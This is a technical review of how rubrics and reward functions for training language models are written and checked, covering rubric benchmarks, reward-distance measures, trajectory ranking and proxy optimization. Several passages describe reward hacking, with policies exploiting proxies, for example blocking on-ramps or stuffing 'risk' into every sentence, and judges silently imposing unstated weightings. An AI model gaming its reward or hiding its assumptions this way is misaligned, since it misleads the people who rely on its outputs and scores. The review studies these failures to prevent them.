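If a language model sees only the request, it may list criteria that almost any response would meet. In *OpenRubrics* (first released in 2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also show the model a preferred and a rejected response and ask what separates them. The model writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules come from explicit requirements in the request, such as "fewer than two paragraphs," and principles describe more general qualities, such as original wording.

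A filter then tests each rubric. The same language model reads the rubric and the responses and predicts which response won. For a request i with a set P_i of labeled pairs, the rubric's accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}_i = \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P_i} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{\ell}_{ab} = \ell_{ab}\big]$$

where ℓ is the recorded choice and ℓ with a hat is the prediction. The rubric must reach at least 0.5, and the training data includes only the pairs it predicts correctly. Many requests have just one pair, so the rubric passes if the model picks the recorded winner.

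Liu and colleagues used the surviving rubrics to train two copies of the small open model Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric from the request alone, and the other uses that rubric to choose between responses. Together they averaged 70.1% on a set of benchmarks for reward models, compared with 57.7% for the same model without this training. Using their choices as preference pairs to train another small model raised its score on WildBench, the test built from real user requests, from 48.7 to 53.6.

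The filter removes rubrics that lead to the wrong answer, but it can't detect a rubric that leads to the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the preferred business summary is short, states the risks and happens to use bullet points. A rubric that rewards only bullet points would pass. The model may also ignore the rubric and choose as it would have without one. If that choice matches the recorded winner 70% of the time, a blank rubric would pass 70% of the time.

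Missing criteria are just as hard to catch. If both summaries in a comparison leave out a legal deadline, a rubric that never mentions deadlines can still predict which one was preferred. When the recorded choice is a mistake, the filter keeps rubrics that justify it and discards those that contradict it.

Liu and colleagues call the recorded choices human labels, but many came from models or programs. In the science and medical data, two reward models ranked the responses. In one instruction-following dataset, programs checked whether each response met the requirements. UltraFeedback's ratings came from AI. For much of the data, then, the filter tests whether one model's judgment matches that of another model or a program, and people's preferences enter only indirectly.

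### Comparing model-written and expert rubrics

A stricter test compares a model's rubric with one that people wrote independently. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), released in March, is such a test. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, each with a recorded human choice. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and math, instruction following, and safety.

The researchers deliberately picked hard pairs. Each pair had to meet at least one of three conditions:

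- The request has several requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon.
- The rejected response looks better on the surface because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.
- Judge models made at least two reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

Two experts each independently wrote a rubric from the request, without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged the two and kept only the criteria that both supported. Most final rubrics had four to six yes-or-no criteria.

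Zhang and colleagues then had each judge choose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the experts' rubric. Each judge's model and settings stayed the same across the three conditions.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Expert rubric | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
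| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The strongest models tested did little better with their own rubrics than with none, and all of them are now well behind the best available models. Two people also evaluated 100 of the pairs to check that the problem lay in the rubrics rather than the judges. They picked the recorded winner 92% of the time with expert rubrics and 61% with Gemini's rubrics. Model judges stayed near 85% even with expert rubrics, partly because they sometimes misapply a correct rubric.

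One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings," without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the assistant to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors a response that assumes 3% and calculates an answer. The gap is widest for safety, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 25% with its own rubrics and 91% with the experts'. Its rubrics often rewarded doing what the user asked when the right response was to refuse. But safety makes up only 7% of the pairs, so it accounts for about 5 of the 27 points.

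### Missing and invented criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics criterion by criterion:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{H}{M} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{U}{K}$$

Recall is the share of the experts' M criteria that have a match in the model's rubric. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's K criteria that match nothing in the experts' rubric. The table covers five published ways of prompting a model for a rubric. The one named OpenRubric uses a prompt in the style of OpenRubrics, without the trained rubric writer.

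| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The low recall is a serious problem because even the best method missed almost half of what the experts considered essential. CheckEval may perform best because it starts from general criteria that people selected.

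The hallucination rates overstate how often models invent requirements, because they count every criterion that doesn't match one of the experts'. If a model writes 15 criteria and five match the experts' five, its hallucination rate is 10/15, or 67%, even if the other ten are sensible. The matching is also strict, and people agreed with the matching model's decisions on 79% of the criteria they checked. A better estimate probably comes from a separate analysis, in which a language model rated 18% of model-written criteria as irrelevant or unnecessary, compared with 10% of the experts' criteria.

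More computation did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57%. Over two rounds of revision, Gemini's accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%. But with two criteria picked at random from the experts' rubric, Gemini reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

### How much the choice of hard pairs matters

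One objection is that RubricBench selects cases on which automatic judges fail. It includes some pairs because judge models reasoned badly about them, and others because the worse response looked better. Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than chance, which would be strange on ordinary pairs.

The 27-point gap therefore applies to hard pairs and probably overstates the average gap, because almost any reasonable rubric is enough to identify the winner of an easy pair. As a made-up example, if hard pairs were 20% of all comparisons and the gap on the rest were 5 points, the overall gap would be 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 5, or about 9 points.

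Selection can't explain everything, though. Shen and colleagues tested model-written rubrics on the 10,200 human choices mentioned earlier, which come from one of RubricBench's source datasets but did not go through the benchmark's filters, so the pairs are more ordinary. GPT-4o matched the human choice 67.1% of the time without a rubric, but only 55.2% of the time with a rubric it had written from the request alone.

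Shen and colleagues reversed this with better methods. They showed the model eight sample responses, and if more than two met a criterion, the model split it into narrower ones. They also removed criteria that favored a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. Accuracy rose to 73.7%. They had no expert rubrics for these pairs, so the size of the gap here is unknown.

Hard pairs may also matter more in training than their share of ordinary conversations suggests. If a rubric rewards long, confident answers that miss the point, the policy will learn to produce more of them, and the pairs the judge compares will start to look like those in RubricBench.

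### Automatic rubrics in late 2026

Rubricon, released in October 2026, is among the strongest automatic methods so far. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics for a request. A judge then applies them to sample responses from a strong model and a weak one, and a program calculates an "edge" for each criterion:

$$e(c) = \bar{v}_{\text{strong}}(c) - \bar{v}_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

The two terms are the shares of strong-model and weak-model responses that meet the criterion. The program keeps the draft with the highest average edge. GPT-5.1 then adds useful criteria from the other drafts and any requirements in the request that the rubric omits. It also writes deliberately bad responses and responses meant to satisfy the whole rubric, and looks for faults that the rubric doesn't penalize. Finally, the system removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive response could meet.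 It runs the adding and removing steps twice.

Tkachenko and colleagues ranked the same eight responses to each request twice, once with these rubrics and once with expert rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.428, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.364 for the selected first drafts and 0.393 for the method from Shen and colleagues. This is progress, but the rankings still often disagree with those from expert rubrics.

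On RubricBench, Rubricon reached 59.8%, half a percentage point more than a coding agent with no restrictions on how it wrote rubrics. This figure excludes about half of all comparisons, those where the pair's scores differed by 0.10 or less. Tkachenko and colleagues attribute the low scores of every method to the benchmark's hard examples. The setup differs from Zhang and colleagues', but the results give no sign that the gap has closed.

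Rubricon did better as a source of rewards. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 health questions and used physician-written rubrics to score its answers to 500 others. The model scored 0.739 after training with Rubricon's rubrics and 0.708 after training with those from Shen and colleagues' method. Two other judge models also favored the Rubricon version. The experiment compared only automatic rubrics, so it doesn't show how much better the physicians' rubrics would have worked as rewards.

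Results in specialized fields vary. In *RubricRAG* (2026), a small model wrote health rubrics that captured the general intent of a request but missed detailed clinical criteria. The rubrics improved when the model was given rubrics for similar requests. Tkachenko and colleagues gave their system expert rubrics from other tasks and saw no improvement. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which uses expert guidance to write rubrics for financial research, matched between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria on three benchmarks, including the specific values the experts expected.

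Rubricon doesn't need human preferences, which makes it cheap but limits what it can learn, because it assumes that the stronger model's responses are better. Suppose 40% of the strong model's summaries and 70% of the weak model's are under 300 words. The length criterion then has an edge of −0.30, so Rubricon removes it, even if readers want short summaries. Developers can add expert notes or preferences to the prompt, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

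## What it means for a translation to be faithful

Researchers have judged translations by whether a robot finished its task, how well a preference summary predicted someone's choices, and how many of an expert's criteria appeared in a rubric. These measures are proxies for fidelity, the degree to which an artifact and the reward derived from it rank behavior as the person would. But people may rank behavior differently once they have seen its consequences, and training can produce behavior that nobody has ranked.

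### Words, intention and endorsement

A translation can be faithful to the person's words, to the intention behind them, or to what the person would endorse after seeing the resulting behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) similarly distinguishes between instructions, intentions and ideal preferences as goals for an AI system.

The wording of a request can differ from its intention, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Similarly, suppose a user tells the writing assistant to keep summaries under 300 words because they have two minutes to read each one. The assistant could pack the details into abbreviations and dense tables, producing a summary that meets the limit but takes ten minutes to read.

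An intention can also be mistaken because, as Gabriel points out, people sometimes lack important information or reason badly. Suppose the user wants only the three largest risks, says so, and gets them. A month later, the company loses a contract because of the fourth-largest. The summary matched both the user's words and the user's intention, but the user would no longer endorse it.

Following a user's words can even give a better result than following their intention. A user who writes "list every risk" may mean only the main ones and be annoyed to get fourteen, but then find that the eleventh is the one that matters.

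The choice of target affects when to ask for feedback. *RLHS* (2025) studies chatbots that advise people on decisions. If users rate the advice during the conversation, training can reward a chatbot for raising their expectations, whether or not the decision works out. The paper proposes simulating the outcome and showing it to the person or model giving feedback before asking for a rating.

Later feedback is also problematic because the system may have changed what the person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a user may be satisfied because the system served them well or because it persuaded them to want something else. For the participants who redefined respect during the apple-picking interviews, earlier and later answers would give different measures of fidelity, and neither is obviously right.

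Studies of translation rarely say whether it should be faithful to a person's words, to their intention, or to what they would endorse after seeing the result. Reward code written from a one-sentence task description starts from the words. RubricBench's experts looked to the intention when they required the assistant to ask for a missing interest rate. People who choose between videos of trained robots come closer to showing what they would endorse, but they see only a short clip, not what happens after months of use.

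### Five levels of evidence

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* sorts the evidence for a reward into five levels. The last column of this table gives invented examples of how a writing assistant could fail.

| Level | Question | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Can the software read the artifact? | Checks of syntax, names, data types and allowed values | A weight says "high" where the program expects a number |
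| Execution | Does it run and give usable numbers? | Tests for crashes, division by zero and extreme values | The program divides by the length of an empty draft |
| Semantic | Does the reward rise and fall with real progress? | Rankings of good and bad examples, and tests that change one relevant detail | Deleting the risks leaves the score unchanged |
| Behavioral | What does a policy do when it maximizes the reward? | Trained policies, with a search for loopholes and unsafe shortcuts | The policy puts the word "risk" in every sentence |
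| Structural | What holds by design, whatever the policy does? | Proofs and audits, such as limits on the size of the reward | Nothing caps the reward for mentioning risks |

Eureka's faulty penalty for spinning would have passed the first two levels. For the semantic level, the review suggests moving an object into or out of its target area without changing the background, then checking that the reward changes in the right direction. The equivalent for a summary is to delete only the sentence about risks.

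A reward can pass a later level while failing an earlier one. For example, structural evidence supports potential-based shaping even when the original reward has the wrong goal.

The gap between semantic and behavioral evidence causes the most trouble, because an artifact can look right until someone uses it. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes how a written description of a user may seem reasonable, with its omissions showing only when a model uses it to imitate the user and gets some of the behavior wrong. Semantic tests also depend on someone deciding in advance which examples are better, so they mostly measure fidelity to words or intentions. Testing whether the person endorses the result requires showing them behavior.

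### Why comparing the numbers fails

If researchers knew the person's true reward function, they might try to measure fidelity by subtracting one set of scores from the other. In Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, the main objection is that this can get the answer backward. Here are invented scores for three drafts under a true reward and three attempts to copy it:

| | True reward | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
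|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short draft with risks | 0.03 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Long draft with risks | 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Long draft without risks | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Straight-line distance from the true reward | 0 | 3.70 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

Copy 1 is the furthest away and ranks the drafts perfectly. Copy 2 is very close and ranks them in reverse.

Two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by three kinds of change: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 2.

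Researchers could instead train a policy on the copied reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that this can mislead, because training may fail even though the reward is right, and a policy may behave well even though the reward is wrong. Copy 3 is an example of the second problem. A policy trained on it writes the short draft with risks, as the user wants. But if a new template makes short drafts impossible, the policy will write the long draft without risks, which the user likes least.

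### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scale. It first puts each reward function R into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here the policy takes action a in state s and reaches state s′. The discount factor is γ, and S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. The expectation subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average for leaving s′. These terms cancel any change that shaping made to the reward because of either state. The last term removes any constant that applies to every step.

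EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a set of test steps and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. When a policy makes a single choice and nothing follows, γ is 0 and the standard form is each score minus the average score for that request. Copy 1 then has a correlation of 1 with the true reward and a distance of 0, while Copy 2 has a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1. Copy 3's correlation and distance are both 0.5, although it leads to the same behavior as the true reward.

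In a maze, EPIC distance also predicted how well policies trained on a learned reward would perform. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards from simulated feedback and used EPIC to measure their distance from the true reward on random movements. A reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.07, and policies trained on it scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 scored by policies trained on the true reward. A reward learned from demonstrations had a distance of 0.57, and its policies scored −27.3. The gap remained when the researchers moved the maze's wall.

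EPIC's random draws can include steps that are impossible in the environment, such as a jump across the room. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), this makes EPIC unreliable for comparing learned rewards, which may give meaningless scores to steps unlike those in their training data.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) uses knowledge of which steps can happen. It is a family of distances with the form

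$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

The function c puts a reward into a standard form, n measures its size so that division removes differences in scale, and m measures the distance between the results. If a standardized reward is zero everywhere, STARC skips the division. One choice for c is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big]$$

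where S′ now includes only states that action a can actually lead to, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, would expect from state s. Averaging over S′ removes the difference between rewards of 4 and 0 and rewards of 2 and 2, which EPIC does not do.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They also proved that a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret and a large distance guarantees high worst-case regret, where regret is how much true reward someone loses by choosing policies with the wrong reward function. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

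Estimates are less accurate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the researchers compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but their estimate from samples was about 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the reward's exact opposite. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order, so such estimates can show which of several artifacts is closest, but not whether the closest one is good.

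The larger obstacle is that both methods need the true reward as a function a computer can evaluate, and nobody has such a function for the user who wants shorter summaries.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

People can rank examples even when they can't write a formula. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to compute a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a full record of what a policy did, such as one drive or one finished draft. For each pair that the person compared, a program checks which trajectory has the higher total reward, then computes

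$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose an interpreting model hears "Too long, and you left out the risks" and writes a reward that subtracts one point for every 100 words. The user ranks five drafts:

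| User's rank | Words | States the risks? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | Yes | −2.5 |
| 2 | 400 | Yes | −4 |
| 3 | 250 | No | −2.5 |
| 4 | 900 | Yes | −9 |
| 5 | 700 | No | −7 |

Five drafts make ten pairs. The reward agrees with the user on seven of them. It reverses two, the second and third drafts and the fourth and fifth, and gives the first and third the same score. The coefficient is

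$$\frac{7-2}{\sqrt{(7+2+1)(7+2+0)}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.53$$

The reward leaves out half of what the user said, although a coefficient of 0.53 might suggest a rough but usable translation. If the user had ranked only the three drafts that state the risks, the coefficient would have been a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend varied examples, which they get from policies partly trained on different rewards. Both examples in a pair should also start from the same situation, such as the same request, because otherwise shaping can change the result.

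Rankings can include gambles as well as certain outcomes. In an example from the same study, a reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, which puts the three outcomes in the right order. But a drive with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing has an average reward of 4, which ranks it above staying parked. A person who would rather stay parked ranks one of the six pairs among these four options differently from the reward function, for a coefficient of 0.67. Driving has a higher average reward than staying parked as long as the chance of a crash is below one in six.

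Published reward functions contain worse mistakes. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that seven of nine reward functions from research on self-driving cars gave a higher total to a car that drove well and crashed halfway to its destination than to one that never left its parking space. A simple reward of +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash has this fault, because a car that completes four stretches and then crashes gets 3, while a parked car gets 0.

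### Does the coefficient help people?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. Participants repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions for a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and a ranking of 12 trajectories, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they also saw the coefficient and a chart. They reported less mental effort when they had the coefficient.

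The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, though, not from a human expert. The same measure determined which reward function counted as better, so participants could do well by picking the larger number. The study shows that the number is useful when it is based on a correct ranking.

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgments and a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos of a simulated spacecraft landing. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match those preferences. All could see the total reward for each video, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final reward functions touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time for the six who saw the coefficient and 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically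 significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. Tuning was slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

The researchers then had a program learn the weights. The coefficient jumps when a pair changes order and is flat in between, so gradient-based training can't optimize it directly. Their Soft-TAC replaces each agreement or disagreement with tanh(αΔG), a smooth function of the difference in total reward ΔG, where α controls how sharply it changes. On the landing task, the learned rewards led to 70% success, compared with 50% for the usual Bradley-Terry training, though the difference could be due to chance. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the preferences favored faster laps, the average best lap was 271 seconds with Soft-TAC and 278 with the usual training.

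Soft-TAC did better in the racing game because it largely ignores pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong. Under the usual training, those pairs pulled the weight on forward progress down to 0.5, while Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0. Ignoring such pairs helps when the labels are mistaken. But the reward model may also get a pair wrong because it can't represent what the person cared about, as with the word-count reward and the risks, and Soft-TAC would then largely ignore the pairs that reveal the problem.

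### How fidelity disappears during training

All these measures depend on which behavior the test includes. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere in the maze except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random movements, smaller than for any of the learned rewards, and nearly zero on an expert's movements. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored about −30, as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the test mixed random and expert movements, which together got around the wall and strayed from the direct route to the goal.

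*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a general definition of when a proxy reward is hackable. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions of an ordinary "base" policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy does.

One example is a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars influence the rest of the traffic. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two normally go together, but the self-driving cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps traffic on the highway flowing freely but leaves the cars on the ramps stuck.

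The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The true reward is the average commute in minutes with a minus sign.

| State of the traffic | Average speed (proxy), mph | True reward | Share of time, ordinary driving | After mild optimization | After full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam | 20 | −60 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Slow | 40 | −40 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Free-flowing | 60 | −20 | 29.9% | 49.9% | 0% |
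| On-ramps blocked | 70 | −200 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Average speed | | | 40 | 48 | 70 |
| Average true reward | | | −40 | −32 | −200 |

Under ordinary driving, the correlation between speed and true reward is 0.93. Mild optimization turns some jams into free-flowing traffic and shortens the average commute by 8 minutes. Full optimization of the same reward function keeps traffic in the one state where the two rewards disagree, with the on-ramps blocked, and adds 160 minutes. A test on ordinary traffic would have missed the problem because the on-ramps were blocked only one-thousandth of the time.

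Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on how badly this can go:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

J is a policy's average reward, π₀ is the base policy and π the new one, and R and R̃ are the true and proxy rewards. Each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. We can compute it for the table by squaring each state's new share of time, dividing by its old share, adding up the results and subtracting 1.

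For the mildly optimized policy, χ² is 0.27, and the formula guarantees an improvement of at least 5.7 minutes. For the fully optimized one, χ² is 999, and the formula allows a loss of up to 170 minutes. The correlation is 0.93 in both cases, so it is good evidence about a policy that stays close to ordinary behavior but almost no evidence about one that departs from it.

The result suggests penalizing χ² during training. Stiennon and colleagues penalize drift from the starting policy for a similar purpose, but their measure of drift grows more slowly for very unusual behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues compared training with and without their penalty in five environments. The table shows the true reward (higher is better).

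| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy, no penalty | Trained on proxy, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Every proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but training on it without a penalty lowered the true reward every time. The gains in the last column are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty. For language models, the usual drift penalty did almost as well, with a score of 16.81.

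In that experiment, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that when AI judgments replace human ones, training optimizes for a model's approximation of human values. A reward can then match its reference closely, before and after optimization, while the reward and the reference both miss the same part of what the person wanted.

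## What the interpreting model adds, overrides and leaves out

An artifact can depart from a person's feedback in three ways. In gap-filling, the interpreting model decides something the feedback doesn't cover. In an override, it decides something contrary to the feedback. In an omission, the artifact lacks a preference the person expressed.

Take the complaint about the business summary again, "Too long, and you left out the risks," and suppose the summary was 600 words long. An interpreting model might write any of these rubrics:

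| Rubric | Distortion |
|---|---|
| At most 300 words; states the main risks; both count equally | Gap-filling, because the user gave no word limit and no weights |
| Covers every section of the proposal in detail; states the main risks | Override, because the user wanted a shorter summary |
| The fewer words, the better | Omission, because the risks are missing |

Each rubric looks reasonable on its own, so nobody can find the distortion without the original remark. The first step is to check whether the user addressed the matter. The user asked for a shorter summary without saying how short, so a limit of 300 words fills a gap. A limit of 700 words would override the request, since it allows summaries longer than the one the user complained about.

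Changing the feedback also helps to distinguish filling a gap from overriding the user. If the model chose a 300-word limit only to fill a gap, the limit should drop to 200 when the user adds "under 200 words, please." If the model keeps the limit at 300, it is now overriding the user.

An omission can do as much damage as an override. Under the third rubric, every sentence about risks uses words without adding to the score, so a policy scores highest by leaving the risks out.

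Some distortions are deliberate or useful. Jin and colleagues built in an override by telling a model to follow safety guidelines whatever the user wanted. In RubricBench, some of the criteria that models added but experts had not included were probably sensible.

### How gaps in feedback become part of the reward

The worry about gap-filling rests on four premises:

1. Feedback leaves trade-offs open. The user wants short summaries and wants the risks, but hasn't said how much extra length the risks justify.
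2. Training needs a complete reward. The policy will write drafts that force this trade-off, and each of them needs a score.
3. The user doesn't supply the missing part, so the interpreting model or the judge does.
4. Nothing in the artifact marks which parts came from the user and which from the model.

If all four hold, training teaches the policy preferences that nobody expressed, and nobody can find them by reading the artifact.

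The second premise has an exception, because a developer who trains on preference pairs can discard the undecided ones. A reward function can't leave a pair undecided, since even equal scores imply that the user is indifferent between the two drafts, which the user never said.

The short draft that omits the risks and the long one that states them illustrate the first premise. The complaint fits a weight of 0.6 on length and 0.4 on risks, which scores the short draft 0.2 higher, but it also fits the reverse weights, which score the long draft 0.2 higher.

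Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, turn this into a test. A verdict has "specification support" only if every weighting that the rubric allows favors the same response. Let x list the differences between the two responses on each criterion, and let 𝒲 be the set of allowed weightings. The possible differences in total score then run from

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w^\top x \quad \text{to} \quad \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w^\top x$$

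If this whole range is above zero, the first response wins, and if it is all below zero, the second wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't determine a winner. When the short draft is compared with the long one, x is +1 for length and −1 for risks. If the weight on risks can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the range runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the rubric doesn't pick a winner. If the user says the weight on risks should be at least 0.6, the range becomes −1 to −0.2, so the long draft wins.

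Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge picks a winner without such support and without stating the extra assumption it needs. The term describes only the decision, not the model's reasoning or intent.

### Do judges fill gaps silently?

To find out, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple exercises such as addition and unit conversion. A program checked each answer against five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289 pairs, the answers matched on all five. In the other 1,345, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion.

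In the main test, judges saw only which answer did better on each criterion, not the answers themselves. When criteria favored different answers, a rule required judges to call the pair undetermined and forbade them to invent weights or decide by counting criteria. Pan and colleagues also ran tests with reasoning turned on and with the full text of the answers.

| Judge | Input | Rule for conflicts | Conflicts in which it picked a winner |
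|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models without reasoning | Results per criterion | Pick no winner | 9% to 81% |
| Three open models with reasoning | Results per criterion | Pick no winner | 2 of 9,720 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Full answers | Pick no winner | 0 of 400 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Full answers | None given | 176 of 400 |

The six models without reasoning made no mistakes on the pairs without conflicts, so they could handle the format. When they picked a winner in a pair with a conflict, the choice often depended on which answer came first. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same answer in both orders, that answer always met more of the criteria. The models were in effect treating all the criteria as equally important, which the rule forbade.

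Reasoning nearly eliminated these violations, but most real rubrics are closer to the one in the last row of the table, which has no rule for conflicts. With that rubric, GPT-6.1-sol, a far stronger model, picked a winner 44% of the time, even though its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of the 176 cases where it picked a winner, it gave no assumption that would justify the choice. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference between the last two rows.

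The fourth premise held up less well on ordinary chatbot answers. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 73 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which several people rate each pair, and let it explain its verdicts. It picked a winner despite a conflict in 36 pairs and stated its assumption in 29 of them. Strong judges can therefore disclose much of what they add if they are allowed to explain. A training pipeline that keeps only the score would still discard the explanation.

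Most comparisons may not need an added assumption. In the HUMAINE dataset, people scored 30,425 comparisons on four criteria. In 78% of them, one response was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. That share may be high because people who like an answer tend to rate everything about it favorably. Rubrics with more criteria also create more chances for the criteria to conflict.

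For the remaining comparisons, Pan and colleagues propose stating the assumption explicitly. They required each of HUMAINE's four criteria to have a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, so a response that wins on three criteria and loses on one always leads by at least 3 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2. This settled another 2.5% of comparisons. The new verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts that needed no assumption. The added assumption was therefore usually right, though riskier than the rubric alone, and stating it made that risk measurable.

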